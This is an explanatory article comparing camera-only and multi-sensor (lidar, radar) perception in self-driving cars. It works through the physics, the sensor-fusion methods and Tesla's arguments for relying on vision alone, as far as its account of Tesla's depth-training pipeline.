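# Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor in self-driving cars, and the risk of relying on one

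## How cameras, lidar and radar measure the road

A self-driving car must continuously track where the road goes, what else is on it, and how fast everything is moving. Tesla does this with cameras alone, a design engineers call vision-only. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, combines cameras with lidar (which times reflected laser light) and radar (which uses reflected radio waves). Most other robotaxi developers do the same.

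Waymo and Tesla both now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo (2026) reports nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles, and Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists unsupervised robotaxis in six metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida. Tesla's service shows that cameras alone are enough to drive a car through a city. It is harder to settle whether they can do so as safely as several kinds of sensor together. Much of that argument depends on what each kind of sensor, or modality, physically measures and what software has to work out afterwards.

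### From readings to driving

Engineers usually divide driving software into perception, prediction and planning. Perception uses sensor readings to identify objects, free space and motion. It might detect a cyclist 20 m ahead, riding at 5 m/s, with a parked van in her path. Prediction estimates what those objects will do next. In this case, the cyclist will probably swing out around the van. Planning then picks a path and a speed that leave her room, and a controller converts the plan into steering and braking. Errors in one stage carry into the next, so if perception places the cyclist 5 m too far away, the car will brake late even if prediction and planning work correctly.

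The three jobs need not be three separate programs. Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, describes Waymo as keeping distinct networks for perception and planning, so that after a mistake its engineers can tell whether the car misunderstood the scene or made a poor choice. Tesla, on Miller's account, uses one end-to-end network that turns camera images into driving commands, and nobody can say for certain why the car braked. The two approaches overlap somewhat. Miller adds that Waymo also trains its system end to end, passing corrections back from one component to another. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, describes software that uses cameras on all four sides to build a model of the area around the car, so Tesla's system also does some form of perception, even if engineers cannot easily inspect it on its own.

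### Level 2 and Level 4

How much a perception error matters depends on who is there to catch it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard most of the industry uses, defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. The dispute over sensors mostly concerns Levels 2 and 4.

At Level 2, or driver assistance, the car steers, accelerates and brakes while a human watches the road and remains responsible. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes this as "You drive, you monitor." The driver backs up the sensors and can still brake if the software misses a stopped truck. At Level 4, or driverless operation, the system does all of the driving within a limited service area, and nobody on board is responsible for watching the road or braking.

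A Level 4 service is limited to its operating domain, the places, speeds and weather in which the developer designed it to drive. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives as examples a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. A developer can leave out any condition that its sensors handle badly, so one can infer little about a car's capability from "Level 4" alone.

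An automation level also applies to the feature in use, not to the vehicle. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which had 1.48 million active subscriptions in mid-2026, is a Level 2 system, as TechSpot notes, and Tesla states that it "does not make the vehicle autonomous". Tesla's robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area run this supervised software with a safety driver, while those in Texas and Florida run without one and fit the description of Level 4. Claims Journal's *Tesla Invites Select Customers to Buy Cybercab for Personal Use* (2026) reports that Tesla has begun offering its two-seat Cybercab to private buyers. The car will drive unsupervised wherever the robotaxi service does, so even a privately owned one would have a defined operating domain.

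Claims Journal dates Tesla's "unsupervised" service to its launch in Austin in June 2025, but Miller reports that those first cars carried safety monitors in the passenger seat.

### Cameras

A camera focuses incoming light onto a grid of pixels. Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures how much light arrives during the exposure. A processor fills in the missing colours and balances the bright and dark parts of the picture. The resulting image records brightness and colour across the lens's field of view, at a much higher resolution than lidar or radar. The newest Waymo camera has 17 million pixels. Traffic lights, road signs, brake lights and lane markings convey information through colour and pattern, so every self-driving car has cameras, whatever other sensors it uses.

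A camera image does not record distance. All the points along one line of sight land on the same pixel, so a small car nearby can produce the same image as a large one further off. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) write in their comparison of the three sensors, in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, that a camera offers depth only through geometric estimation.

The classic way to estimate it is triangulation with two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant one in nearly the same position. If f is the focal length in pixels, B the spacing between the cameras and d the shift in pixels, the distance is

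Z = f × B / d

Take f = 2,000 pixels and B = 0.3 m. An object 50 m away then shifts by 12 pixels between the images, and one 100 m away by 6. Software cannot match the two images perfectly, and a small matching error dd produces a distance error of

dZ = Z² × dd / (f × B)

The error in a stereo camera's distance estimate grows with the square of the distance. With a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, which is a good result, the estimate is off by about 4 cm at 10 m, 1 m at 50 m, 4 m at 100 m and 17 m at 200 m. A wider spacing between the cameras or a longer lens reduces the error in proportion, although a longer lens also narrows the view.

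An error of 4 m at 100 m probably doesn't matter much for deciding whether to start braking, since 96 m and 104 m call for much the same response. It is a bigger problem when a camera system calculates speed by subtracting one uncertain distance from another. Two readings a tenth of a second apart could easily differ by 5 m when nothing has moved, which would imply a closing speed of 50 m/s. Software therefore smooths its estimates over many frames, which works but takes time.

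Cameras can detect a vehicle without measuring its distance precisely. Miller cites Tesla's estimate that its cameras can see vehicles about 250 m ahead on a highway. The pair of cameras in the example above might well detect a vehicle that far away, but they would measure its distance only to within about 26 m.

A single moving camera can also triangulate, using two successive frames as the two views and the distance travelled between them as the spacing. At 20 m/s a car covers 2 m in a tenth of a second, which is a much wider spacing than 0.3 m. But the car is moving towards the things it most needs to measure, and a point directly ahead does not shift in the image at all. A post 100 m ahead and 2 m to one side shifts by only 0.8 pixel during those 2 m of travel, compared with 40 pixels if the car had moved 2 m sideways. Other road users also move between frames, which complicates the calculation.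 The German engineer Ernst Dickmanns relied on motion in this way in the automated Mercedes sedans he built in 1994. Miller recounts that the system needed several frames to work out a distance, which was fine for slowly overtaking a car but dangerous when one suddenly cut in.

Motion in a camera's images can be used to calculate the time left until a collision, which is often the number that matters for braking, without knowing the distance or the speed. The image of a car grows as the gap closes, and dividing the image's width by the rate at which that width is growing gives the time left.

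A neural network trained on many images with known distances can also estimate depth from a single picture, using much the same cues as people do. One cue is size. Most cars are about 1.8 m wide, so with the lens above, a car that spans 36 pixels is about 100 m away. Another is the point where the car's wheels meet the road, since on flat ground a point nearer the horizon is further away. Wrong assumptions cause errors. If the car is actually 10% wider than the assumed 1.8 m, it is also 10% further away, an error of about 10 m at this range. Such cues are less reliable for unfamiliar objects.

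One common argument against cameras is that they take longer than lidar to measure distance. Miller imagines a car cresting a hill to find a stopped vehicle on the other side. Lidar would measure the distance to that vehicle at once, while a camera-only car would need more time to estimate it from stereo or motion. Estimating distance from motion does require at least two frames, but stereo and learned cues can each give a rough first estimate from a single instant, so the delay may be shorter than Miller suggests.

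### Lidar

Lidar supplies its own light. In the most common design a laser fires a very short pulse in a known direction, a detector picks up the reflection, and a clock measures the time t between the two. The pulse travels out and back at the speed of light, c, so the distance is

R = c × t / 2

An echo from 100 m away returns after 667 billionths of a second. Light travels 30 cm in one billionth of a second, so a timing error of that size changes the measured distance by 15 cm, because the light travels out and back. Measuring distance to within a centimetre or two requires timing the echo to within about a tenth of a billionth of a second.

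Unlike the error from a pair of cameras, the error from lidar's clock does not grow with distance. A clock that is off by a tenth of a billionth of a second gives an error of 1.5 cm whether the object is 10 m or 100 m away. In practice, echoes weaken with distance, which makes their arrival time harder to measure, so the error does increase a little, and past a certain range the echo can't be distinguished from noise. Even so, at 100 m lidar can be about a hundred times more precise than the camera pair in the example above. Waymo describes centimetre-scale accuracy as critical around pedestrians, cyclists and opening car doors, where half a metre can determine whether the car hits them.

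Each lidar pulse measures one point, so the sensor has to steer its beam to cover a scene. Possenti and colleagues list the usual ways to do this: a spinning assembly, a tiny moving mirror, or an array that steers the light electronically. The thousands of measured points form a point cloud, a 3D picture of the surfaces around the car. Spinning units have a very wide field of view, but solid-state lidars have a narrow one (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025, *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*), so a car with solid-state units needs several to cover every direction.

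Lidar's weakness at long range is that its points are sparse. Suppose neighbouring beams are a tenth of a degree apart. At 10 m the beams are less than 2 cm apart, and a pedestrian half a metre wide reflects nearly 30 columns of points. At 100 m the beams are 17 cm apart, and the same pedestrian reflects about three columns. Each point is accurate, but three columns give software little information for telling a person from a post.

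Pulsed lidar does not measure speed directly, so software has to derive it by comparing successive point clouds. This works much better than with cameras because lidar measures distance so precisely. With distance errors of 1.5 cm, two scans a tenth of a second apart give speed to about 0.2 m/s, provided the software has matched the same surface in both. A newer type of lidar emits a continuous beam of changing frequency and compares it with the returning light to measure distance and speed together, as radar does.

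Lidar can locate a traffic light to within centimetres, but it cannot detect whether the light is red because it does not record colour. It does record how strongly each point reflects, which is enough to pick out bright lane paint on dark asphalt.

### Radar

Radar also uses echoes, but with a much longer wave. Car radars typically transmit at 77 to 79 GHz, according to Possenti and colleagues, a wavelength of just under 4 mm. Most send a rapid series of chirps, each rising in frequency. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter is sending at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. A chirp that sweeps through 1 GHz can separate objects whose distances from the radar differ by 15 cm.

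Radar is especially good at measuring speed. Waves that reflect off an approaching object return at a higher frequency. This change, called the Doppler shift, is 2v/λ for an object closing at speed v, where λ is the wavelength. At 77 GHz and 30 m/s, roughly motorway speed, the shift is about 15 kHz. That is tiny compared with the signal's frequency, but the electronics can extract it by tracking how the echo changes from one chirp to the next. Observing for 20 milliseconds is enough to distinguish speeds 0.1 m/s apart, without subtracting uncertain distances or smoothing over many frames. However, the shift measures only motion along the line of sight, so a pedestrian stepping straight across the car's path produces almost none.

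Radar measures direction poorly. The smallest angle an antenna can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width, or about 2 degrees for a car radar antenna 10 cm wide. At 100 m, that angle spans about 4 m, which is more than the width of a traffic lane. Two cars side by side at the same distance and speed can therefore merge into one echo, although the radar can still separate them if one is moving faster. Many older car radars also measured height poorly or not at all, which made it hard to tell a bridge over the road from a truck standing on it. According to Wei and colleagues, this low resolution is why radar contributes little to classifying objects or mapping the scene in detail.

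Newer imaging radar resolves finer detail than conventional radar, largely by using many antennas together. Each transmitter sends a distinguishable signal, so every pairing of a transmitter with a receiver acts as an antenna in its own position. Twelve transmitters and sixteen receivers therefore make 192 virtual antennas. These can form a line nearly twice as wide as the physical unit, so a 10 cm unit resolves about 1 degree, or 2 m at 100 m, and resolution improves in proportion to the unit's width. Designers can also use some of the antennas to measure height. Waymo says its imaging radar produces dense maps that track the distance, velocity and size of objects, where a conventional radar returns a handful of points. A resolution of 1 degree is still about ten times coarser than the lidar beams in the example above, so imaging radar can outline a vehicle but cannot record the finer detail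 that lidar and cameras do.

| Modality | Measures directly | Must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Direction, brightness and colour of light | Distance, speed, physical size, what the object is |
| Lidar (pulsed) | Distance and direction of each point, strength of reflection | Speed, what the object is |
| Radar | Distance, speed along the line of sight, approximate direction | Sideways speed, exact outline, what the object is |

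## How readings from different sensors are combined

A camera can record that a traffic light is red but not how far away it is, while lidar can measure the distance but not the color. Sensor fusion combines such readings into one estimate of the car's surroundings. The software must first match readings that came from the same object, such as a patch of pixels, a cluster of laser points and a radar echo from one cyclist. To match them, it needs each sensor's position on the car and the time of each reading.

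### Placing every sensor in one coordinate frame

Each sensor measures positions relative to itself. A lidar on the roof might place a pedestrian 20 m ahead and well below it, while a radar in the front bumper places the same pedestrian 18 m ahead and level with it. *RLCNet* (2025) defines extrinsic calibration as determining the sensors' relative positions and orientations in a common coordinate frame. Calibrating a pair of sensors means finding six numbers, three for the rotation between them and three for the offset.

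Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVision*, set out the standard way to find which pixel a lidar point belongs to. Software first moves the point from the lidar's frame into the camera's:

P_C = R × P_L + t

Here P_L is the position that the lidar measured, R is the rotation and t is the offset. If the converted point lies X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead, its pixel is

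u = f × X / Z + c_x and v = f × Y / Z + c_y

where f is the focal length in pixels and (c_x, c_y) is the centre of the image. Software discards points that fall behind the camera or outside the picture. If several points land on one pixel it keeps the nearest, since that surface would hide the others.

An error in the measured rotation between the lidar and the camera does the most harm at long range. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an error of half a degree shifts every lidar point by about 17 pixels in the image. A pedestrian half a metre wide spans 100 pixels at 10 m, so most of her points still land on her. At 50 m she spans only 20 pixels, and nearly all of her points land on whatever is beside her. An error in the offset between the two sensors matters more up close, because 5 cm shifts a point by 20 pixels at 5 m but only 2 pixels at 50 m.

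Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, cite sensor drift of 0.5 to 2 degrees in deployed vehicles, caused by heat, vibration and stress on the mountings. To test the effect of such errors, they deliberately altered the camera positions supplied to their own camera-lidar detector. They scored it on nuScenes, a public set of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore, using a measure that combines detection accuracy with errors in position, size, heading and speed. An error of 0.5 degrees and 5 cm lowered the score from 73.2 to 70.8 out of 100, and doubling the error lowered it to 67.9. These scores are averages over all objects within 50 m of the car, so the loss is probably larger for small, distant objects.

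Developers can also check calibration while the car is driving. *Cal or No Cal?* (2025) presents a detector that flags misaligned cameras and lidars in real time, and RLCNet re-estimates the alignment of camera, lidar and radar together.

### Matching readings in time

A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 1.5 m in 50 milliseconds. If its lidar measures a parked van at 40 m and its camera takes a picture 50 ms later, the van is 38.5 m away in the picture. Software can correct for this because the car measures its own motion. Correcting for the motion of other road users is harder. An oncoming car at 30 m/s closes the gap by a further 1.5 m in the same interval, and the software still has to estimate that car's speed.

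Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *The Matter of Time*, calculated how much timing error a detector can tolerate. In their test, the box drawn around a car from lidar data and the box drawn from the camera image must share at least half of the total area they cover. For a car 4.09 m long, the boxes can be up to 1.36 m apart. That allows a timing error of 273 ms at 5 m/s but only 68 ms at 20 m/s. By the same calculation, the limit at 30 m/s is 45 ms.

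For good timing, sensors must take their readings at the same time, and each reading needs an accurate timestamp. Liu and colleagues trigger their cameras with a dedicated circuit, because commands sent through ordinary software arrive after unpredictable delays. Their first product also set its clocks with the protocol that ordinary computers use, which left differences of up to 20 ms between sensors. A car moving at 30 m/s travels 0.6 m in that time. A more precise protocol reduced the difference to about a tenth of a millisecond, in which the car travels 3 mm.

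Even with perfect clocks, a spinning lidar takes its measurements over a whole sweep rather than at one moment. If it turns ten times a second, a car driving at 30 m/s moves 3 m during each sweep. Engineers therefore trigger each camera as the laser passes through that camera's field of view. *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) found that the best trigger delays for three cameras used with a roadside lidar were 30, 50 and 65 ms.

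*Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (Fan, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement at the robotaxi developer Zoox. Its lidars and cameras are synchronized, while its radars fire at staggered times so that they don't interfere with each other. Software uses the car's motion to shift every lidar and radar point to where it would have been when the camera took its picture. It also gives the neural network each point's age, which can help the network account for things that moved in the meantime.

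Readings taken at the right moment can still arrive late because of delays in processing or transmission. When Fan and colleagues gave their network camera images that were 100 ms old, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed objects and false alarms, fell from 52.8% to 36.6% for cars and from 28.2% to 6.3% for pedestrians. They then retrained it with deliberately mistimed data, about 1.25% as much as the normal data. On the same late images, the retrained network scored 52.1% for cars and 26.8% for pedestrians, almost as high as the original network had scored with images that arrived on time. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that delaying lidar data by a single frame cut detection accuracy by up to 88.5%.

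### Early, feature-level and late fusion

Once the readings are aligned, software can combine them at different stages. Wei and colleagues describe three families of fusion, which apply the same three steps in different orders. D1 and D2 are the raw data from two sensors. E extracts features, which are learned numerical descriptions of what is in the data. H turns features into detections, and G joins the two streams.

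| Family | Order of steps |
|---|---|
| Early (raw data) | H(E(G(D1, D2))) |
| Feature-level | H(G(E(D1), E(D2))) |
| Late (finished detections) | G(H(E(D1)), H(E(D2))) |

Early fusion joins the data before a detector has discarded any of it, so a network can learn from faint patterns that span both sensors. PointPainting (2020), for example, labels each pixel by what it probably shows and attaches that label to any lidar point that lands there. Wei and colleagues note that some researchers place it partway towards feature-level fusion, because a network produces the labels. Joining point by point makes the method sensitive to errors in calibration and timing. It also tends to keep only the sparser sensor's level of detail, since a pixel that no laser point hits adds nothing to the labelled points. If the camera fails, the points arrive without labels, and a network trained only on labelled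 points may perform very badly.

In late fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector, and software merges the resulting lists of objects. If one sensor fails, the software still receives the other's list in the usual form. Late fusion also seems to tolerate delay better. *V2VSSC* (2024) tested all three types of fusion on vehicles that share their sensor data by radio. With a delay of 400 ms, late fusion still did about 3.5% better than no sharing, while the other two had lost nearly all their advantage.

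The drawback of late fusion is that each detector discards weak evidence before it can be combined with the other's. Suppose that a pedestrian is present at one in a hundred places like the one ahead. The camera's detector and the lidar's detector each put the probability of a pedestrian there at 40%, and both discard anything below 50%, so the merged list contains no pedestrian. But each detector's evidence raises the probability from 1% to 40%, and if their errors are independent, the two together raise it to about 98%. A late-fusion system can avoid some of this loss by also passing on low-scoring candidates.

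Feature-level fusion first processes each sensor's data separately, then combines the results before any one sensor's data has been turned into a list of objects. It keeps much of the weak evidence that late fusion loses, and each sensor can have a network suited to its data. Wei and colleagues call it the most widely used approach. Its weakness is that the later stages come to depend on every input. Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, point out that tightly coupled designs are built on the assumption that sensors are always available, and *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) describes a substantial loss of performance when camera or lidar data are missing or corrupted.

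### Merging two distances

Late fusion is the easiest kind of sensor fusion to work through by hand. Suppose a camera measures the distance to the car ahead as 60 m, give or take 5 m, and a radar measures it as 54 m, give or take 0.5 m. A plain average would be 57 m, but this ignores that the radar is ten times more precise.

The standard method weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, the square of its typical error σ:

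x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The camera's weight is 1/25, or 0.04, and the radar's is 1/0.25, or 4. The fused distance is therefore (0.04 × 60 + 4 × 54) / 4.04, or about 54.1 m. Its typical error is 1/√4.04, or just under 0.5 m. If the two errors are independent and neither sensor consistently reads too high or too low, no other weighting gives a smaller typical error.

The camera hardly changes the fused distance, which comes almost entirely from the radar, but it supplies nearly all of the direction. If the camera measures direction to within 0.1 degrees and the radar to within 1 degree, their sideways errors at 54 m are about 9 cm and 94 cm, and the same formula gives the camera 99% of the weight.

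Before combining the readings, software should check that they belong to the same vehicle. Here they differ by 6 m, and the typical error of that difference is √(5² + 0.5²), or about 5 m, so they could easily be of the same car. If the camera had put the car at 80 m, the gap would be more than five times the typical error. Averaging would still give a precise-looking 54.3 m, even though there would probably be two vehicles or an error in one of the readings.

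Many systems extend this calculation over time with a Kalman filter, which predicts each object's current position and combines the prediction with new readings using the same kind of weighting. Timing errors make these estimates less accurate too. In *Self-Assessment and Correction of Sensor Synchronization* (2024), a filter tracking one vehicle with two sensors produced larger jumps as the timing offset between the sensors grew.

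### When only one sensor detects an object

Suppose the camera's detector finds a stopped vehicle 60 m ahead and the radar software finds nothing. With only one distance, the software that combines the readings has nothing to average and must determine whether the vehicle exists. The camera's detector might have classified a shadow as a car, or the radar software might have filtered out a real echo as if it came from a bridge or a sign. Radar can also report an obstacle when the camera's detector finds none, because highly reflective surroundings can produce what Possenti and colleagues describe as "ghost targets" where there is no obstacle.

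When the camera detects a stopped vehicle and the radar doesn't, how much weight the radar should get depends on how often it misses stopped vehicles. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 stretches of road contain a stopped vehicle. The camera's detector finds 95 of these vehicles and also reports one on 99 of the 9,900 stretches without any, a false alarm rate of 1%. Based on the camera alone, the chance that a detected vehicle is real is then 49%.

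If the radar detects only 60% of stopped vehicles, it will miss 38 of the 95 that the camera found. Assuming the radar has a 1% false alarm rate, it will also detect nothing in about 98 of the camera's 99 false alarms. A camera detection without a radar detection is therefore real 38 times out of 136, or 28% of the time. If the radar instead detects 99% of stopped vehicles, such a camera detection is real only about 1% of the time.

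Most people would want a car to brake for a 28% chance of hitting a stopped vehicle. At 1%, the right choice is less clear, because braking hard when nothing is ahead can cause a crash from behind. The developer therefore has to choose how high the calculated probability must be before the car brakes. A developer who uses a simple rule, such as "brake if either sensor detects something" or "brake only if both do", makes that choice implicitly.

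The reliability figures used to combine readings must also match the conditions. A radar that detects 99% of stopped vehicles when new may detect far fewer with ice on its cover, and a lack of detections is then much weaker evidence that no stopped vehicle is ahead. Possenti and colleagues note that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it, so developers need separate software to diagnose the fault.

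### A feature-level design, step by step

In feature-level fusion, a network learns from labelled examples how to weigh conflicting readings from different sensors. A recent detector, built by Narayanan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, combines six cameras with one lidar in this way. It represents the surroundings as a bird's-eye-view grid of 200 × 200 cells. Each cell is half a metre on a side, so the grid extends 50 m in every direction. That is enough for city streets but gives less than two seconds' warning at 30 m/s.

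Camera information is hard to place in the grid because an image doesn't record distances. Lift-Splat-Shoot (2020) introduced one solution, in which a network estimates how likely each pixel is to be at each of many distances. If the estimate for a pixel is 70% at 40 m and 30% at 45 m, the network adds the pixel's features to both cells in those proportions. BEVFormer (2022) instead starts from each cell and gathers features from the parts of the images where that cell would appear. Narayanan and colleagues use BEVFormer's method and combine several successive frames so that the grid captures motion.

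Lidar points already have positions, so they are simpler to place. The software sorts them into cubes 30 cm across, and a network turns their contents into features on the same 200 × 200 grid. Each cell then has one set of features from the cameras and another from the lidar. BEVFusion (2023) established the use of a shared grid for both sensors.

The two sets do not always line up, because calibration drifts and a camera's estimate of distance can easily be off by more than one half-metre cell. Narayanan and colleagues add a small network that compares the two grids and learns to correct the offset between them. In the calibration test described above, the version with this module scored 74.8 with no disturbance and 71.6 with the largest one, a loss of 3.2 points, compared with 5.3 for the version without it. *ESAFusion* (2026) notes that lidar and radar measurements of the same object also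 often fall into different cells, and deals with this by searching a 3 × 3 block of cells around each radar reading.

The next step is attention, a calculation in which each cell's camera features draw on the most relevant lidar features, and vice versa. A few nearby lidar points can then support a camera feature that suggests a pedestrian. TransFusion (2022) had already used attention to match lidar detections with image features without relying on a fixed link between point and pixel.

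The network then decides how far to trust each sensor in each cell. It calculates a gate g between 0 and 1 from signs of reliability such as the number of lidar points in the cell, the spread of the camera's depth estimates, and the distance from the car. It also estimates a variance for each sensor. If C and L are the camera and lidar features, the fused features are

F = (g × C/σ_C² + (1 − g) × L/σ_L²) / (g/σ_C² + (1 − g)/σ_L²)

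This is inverse-variance weighting again, with an extra gate and learned variances. If g is 0.5, the network might estimate a variance of 1 for the camera and 4 for the lidar in a distant cell with few lidar points, which gives the camera 80% of the weight. In a nearby cell with many lidar points, the lidar's variance might be 0.25. If the camera's variance is still 1, its share falls to 20%.

Finally, the network picks out likely objects from the grid, checks that they are physically plausible (for example, that they don't overlap or float above the road) and produces a 3D box for each. The network's advantage over BEVFusion grows from 1.5 points within 20 m to 5.5 points beyond 30 m. This is consistent with flexible weighting helping most where lidar points are sparse, but the two systems differ in many other ways, so the gate may not account for all of the improvement. The whole process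 takes about 75 ms on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, and a car at 30 m/s travels more than 2 m in that time.

### Training with inputs removed

A network that always receives lidar data during training can learn to rely on it almost completely, and then fail if the lidar fails. To prevent this, developers use modality dropout, which randomly removes one sensor's data during training. Narayanan and colleagues do this with a probability of 15%. Fan and colleagues do it 20% of the time, replacing the features from the camera, lidar or radar with zeros. The network still has to find the labelled objects, so it learns to use data from the remaining sensors. The Qualcomm detector can keep working without its cameras or its lidar, though less accurately.

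Modality dropout prepares a network for a sensor that supplies no data, but a camera with snow on its lens still supplies an image, and the network may treat the white blur as information. In *RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026), adding a camera to an existing detector that used lidar and radar lowered its score from 38.8 to 25.4 in scenes where snow, rain or fog obscured the entire image.

To fix this, the researchers explicitly trained the network to identify which parts of an image are reliable. They labelled images as clean, partly obscured or fully obscured, and used those labels to train a comparison between the camera's features and the lidar and radar features for the same place. They then used the results as training targets for a small network that estimates the reliability of each part of an image from the camera alone. While the car is driving, the detector gives less weight to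 features from unreliable areas before placing them in the grid. With this change, it scored 38.4 in the fully obscured scenes, about the same as without a camera, and did better than the original detector in clear and partly obscured scenes.

The network needed explicit training to estimate reliability. When Park and colleagues had it learn reliability only from whether its final detections were correct, it did worse than a version with no reliability estimate.

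### Several sensors in an end-to-end model

An end-to-end model can use the same methods, but its training rewards good driving as well as, or instead of, accurate boxes. TransFuser, an early example, uses attention to combine camera and lidar features at several levels of detail, then plans a path from the result. *MOJITO* (2026) starts planning sooner. It has separate 12-layer branches for images, lidar and the driving plan, which exchange information through attention at every layer, so the unfinished plan can influence which details the model takes from each sensor.

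Waymo's cars combine sensor readings in a distinct stage of a larger model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Sensor Fusion Encoder" that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces both a list of objects and learned features for later stages. A vision-language model, which handles images and text together, interprets unusual or complicated scenes. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows that a third component uses the outputs of both to predict what other road users will do and to produce driving actions. The fusion encoder is there largely for speed. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "milliseconds really matter" when, for example, an object appears from behind a parked car. The explicit list of objects also lets Waymo check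 the model's decisions while the car is driving.

Most vision-language models accept only images and text, which makes lidar awkward to add. Kirchner and colleagues therefore train a network to turn lidar points into a realistic picture, which they blend with the camera image when the scene is dark. The picture can show the model where a parked car is at night, but its colours are guesses, so it doesn't help the model read traffic lights.

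Developers can also remove one sensor from an end-to-end model designed for two. *ProDrive* (2026) describes a camera-only version of TransFuser that replaced the lidar input with fixed information about position and still drove competitively. The model was trained to choose a path, which it could often do without measuring exact distances.

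## The case for cameras alone

If a driving model can lose its lidar and still choose good paths, a developer might ask whether the car needs lidar at all. Tesla's engineers say it does not. On its *AI & Robotics* page, the company calls advanced AI for vision and planning "the only way to achieve a general solution" to self-driving. Most of the public arguments come from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, Andrej Karpathy, who led its AI work until 2022, and Ashok Elluswamy, who leads it now. On Tesla's (2026) results call in July, Elluswamy said that "so-called experts" had always claimed safe driving takes lidar, radar, detailed maps "and the entire kitchen sink", and that Tesla's first 380,000 unsupervised miles showed otherwise.

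Some of these arguments are that cameras are enough, and some are that extra sensors do harm. Others are about cost and training data, and could be sound even if adding lidar would make each car safer.

### Humans drive by sight

At a 2019 presentation called Autonomy Day, Karpathy reminded the audience that they had driven there using vision and their own neural nets. "You were not shooting lasers out of your eyes," he said, as Miller recounts. According to Teslarati, Musk similarly told investors in April 2024 that "our entire road network is designed for biological neural nets and eyes".

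The argument is that people drive with two eyes, so the light that reaches two eyes must carry enough information for driving. A Tesla has eight cameras that cover every direction at once, and its software never gets tired or looks at a phone. Human error contributes to over 90% of crashes, by Miller's figure, and some of that error is inattention. A car that saw no better than a person but always paid attention could therefore be much safer than a human driver.

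However, people rely on more than images when they drive. EVKX's *Camera-Only vs Multimodal Sensing* lists memory, physical intuition and the ability to direct their gaze, move their head and stop when uncertain. Miller adds hearing, which picks up sirens, and the feeling of a car losing grip. A developer can fill some of these gaps without lidar by adding microphones and motion sensors, which are cheap.

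The eye is harder to match. People with normal sight can make out detail about a sixtieth of a degree across at the centre of their gaze, while each pixel of the 2,000-pixel camera in the earlier examples covers about a thirty-fifth of a degree. The camera does keep that resolution across its whole picture, whereas the eye sees fine detail only in a small central patch that it has to keep moving. Miller judges that cameras still can't equal the eye in the dark, when it relies on rod cells, which are separate receptors for dim light.

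The comparison with human drivers also has to account for the brain. In *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors* (Brad Ideas, 2022), Brad Templeton points out that aircraft don't flap their wings to fly as birds do. Engineers usually make up for what a machine does worse than an animal by using what it does better. Tesla's approach gives up that option for sensing, so its software has to make up the difference.

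Even a perfect analogy would show only that cameras can support driving at a human level. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov accepts that they can. In Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026), he calls cameras "a very reasonable way to go" for a developer who wants to roughly match human drivers or assist them. But for much safer driving, he says, weak sensing gives "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". Musk's target is also well above the human level. He told investors on Tesla's July call that most of the 30,000 to 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States get no press, but that if Tesla injured even one person it would be "worldwide headline news" and regulators would clamp down.

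### Signs, signals and gestures

Karpathy also argued in 2019 that vision "really understands the full details" of a road. Those details include a police officer's raised hand, a cyclist's glance over her shoulder, and the lights, signs and markings that give every self-driving car a reason to carry cameras. In Templeton's summary of a later interview, Karpathy concludes that vision is necessary for driving and should also be sufficient, and that if it is, other sensors cost more than they are worth.

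Hardly anyone disputes that self-driving cars need vision, but that doesn't show that vision is enough. A Waymo has lidar as well as cameras, so it loses none of this visual information. Road engineers design signs to be easy to see, but a car must also deal with things that nobody has made easy to see, such as a fallen ladder, a deer or a pedestrian in dark clothes. For these, it mainly needs to detect that something solid is there and measure how far away it is.

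### Learning depth from video

In a 2021 talk, Karpathy said the "big question" was whether artificial networks could work out depth and velocity from images as people do, and he answered with "an unequivocal yes" (TechTalks, *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar*, 2021).

Tesla's engineers trained a network on labelled examples to estimate depth. They gathered a million ten-second videos, about 116 days of footage, containing 6 billion objects, each labelled with a box, a distance and a velocity. That is far too many to label by hand, so large networks did most of the labelling offline and people corrected the results.

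Labelling offline helps because the software can use later frames to correct earlier ones. Suppose a parked van is 100 m ahead. The camera pair in the earlier example could measure its distance only to within about 4 m. A few seconds later the van is 10 m ahead, and the same cameras can measure its distance to within about 4 cm. Adding the 90 m that the car has driven gives the original distance, probably to within a metre. The network that will run in the car can then train on the first frame with that distance as the correct answer.

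The engineers also used radar to check the labels, so radar helped to train the network that replaced it in Tesla's cars.

Tesla then ran the new network in customers' cars in "shadow mode", without letting it control anything. Software compared its output with the older network's output, the radar data and the driver's actions. More than 200 triggers picked out clips worth studying, for example when detections of an object from two cameras didn't match or when the car entered a tunnel. The engineers went through seven rounds of correcting the labels, retraining the network and sending it out again.

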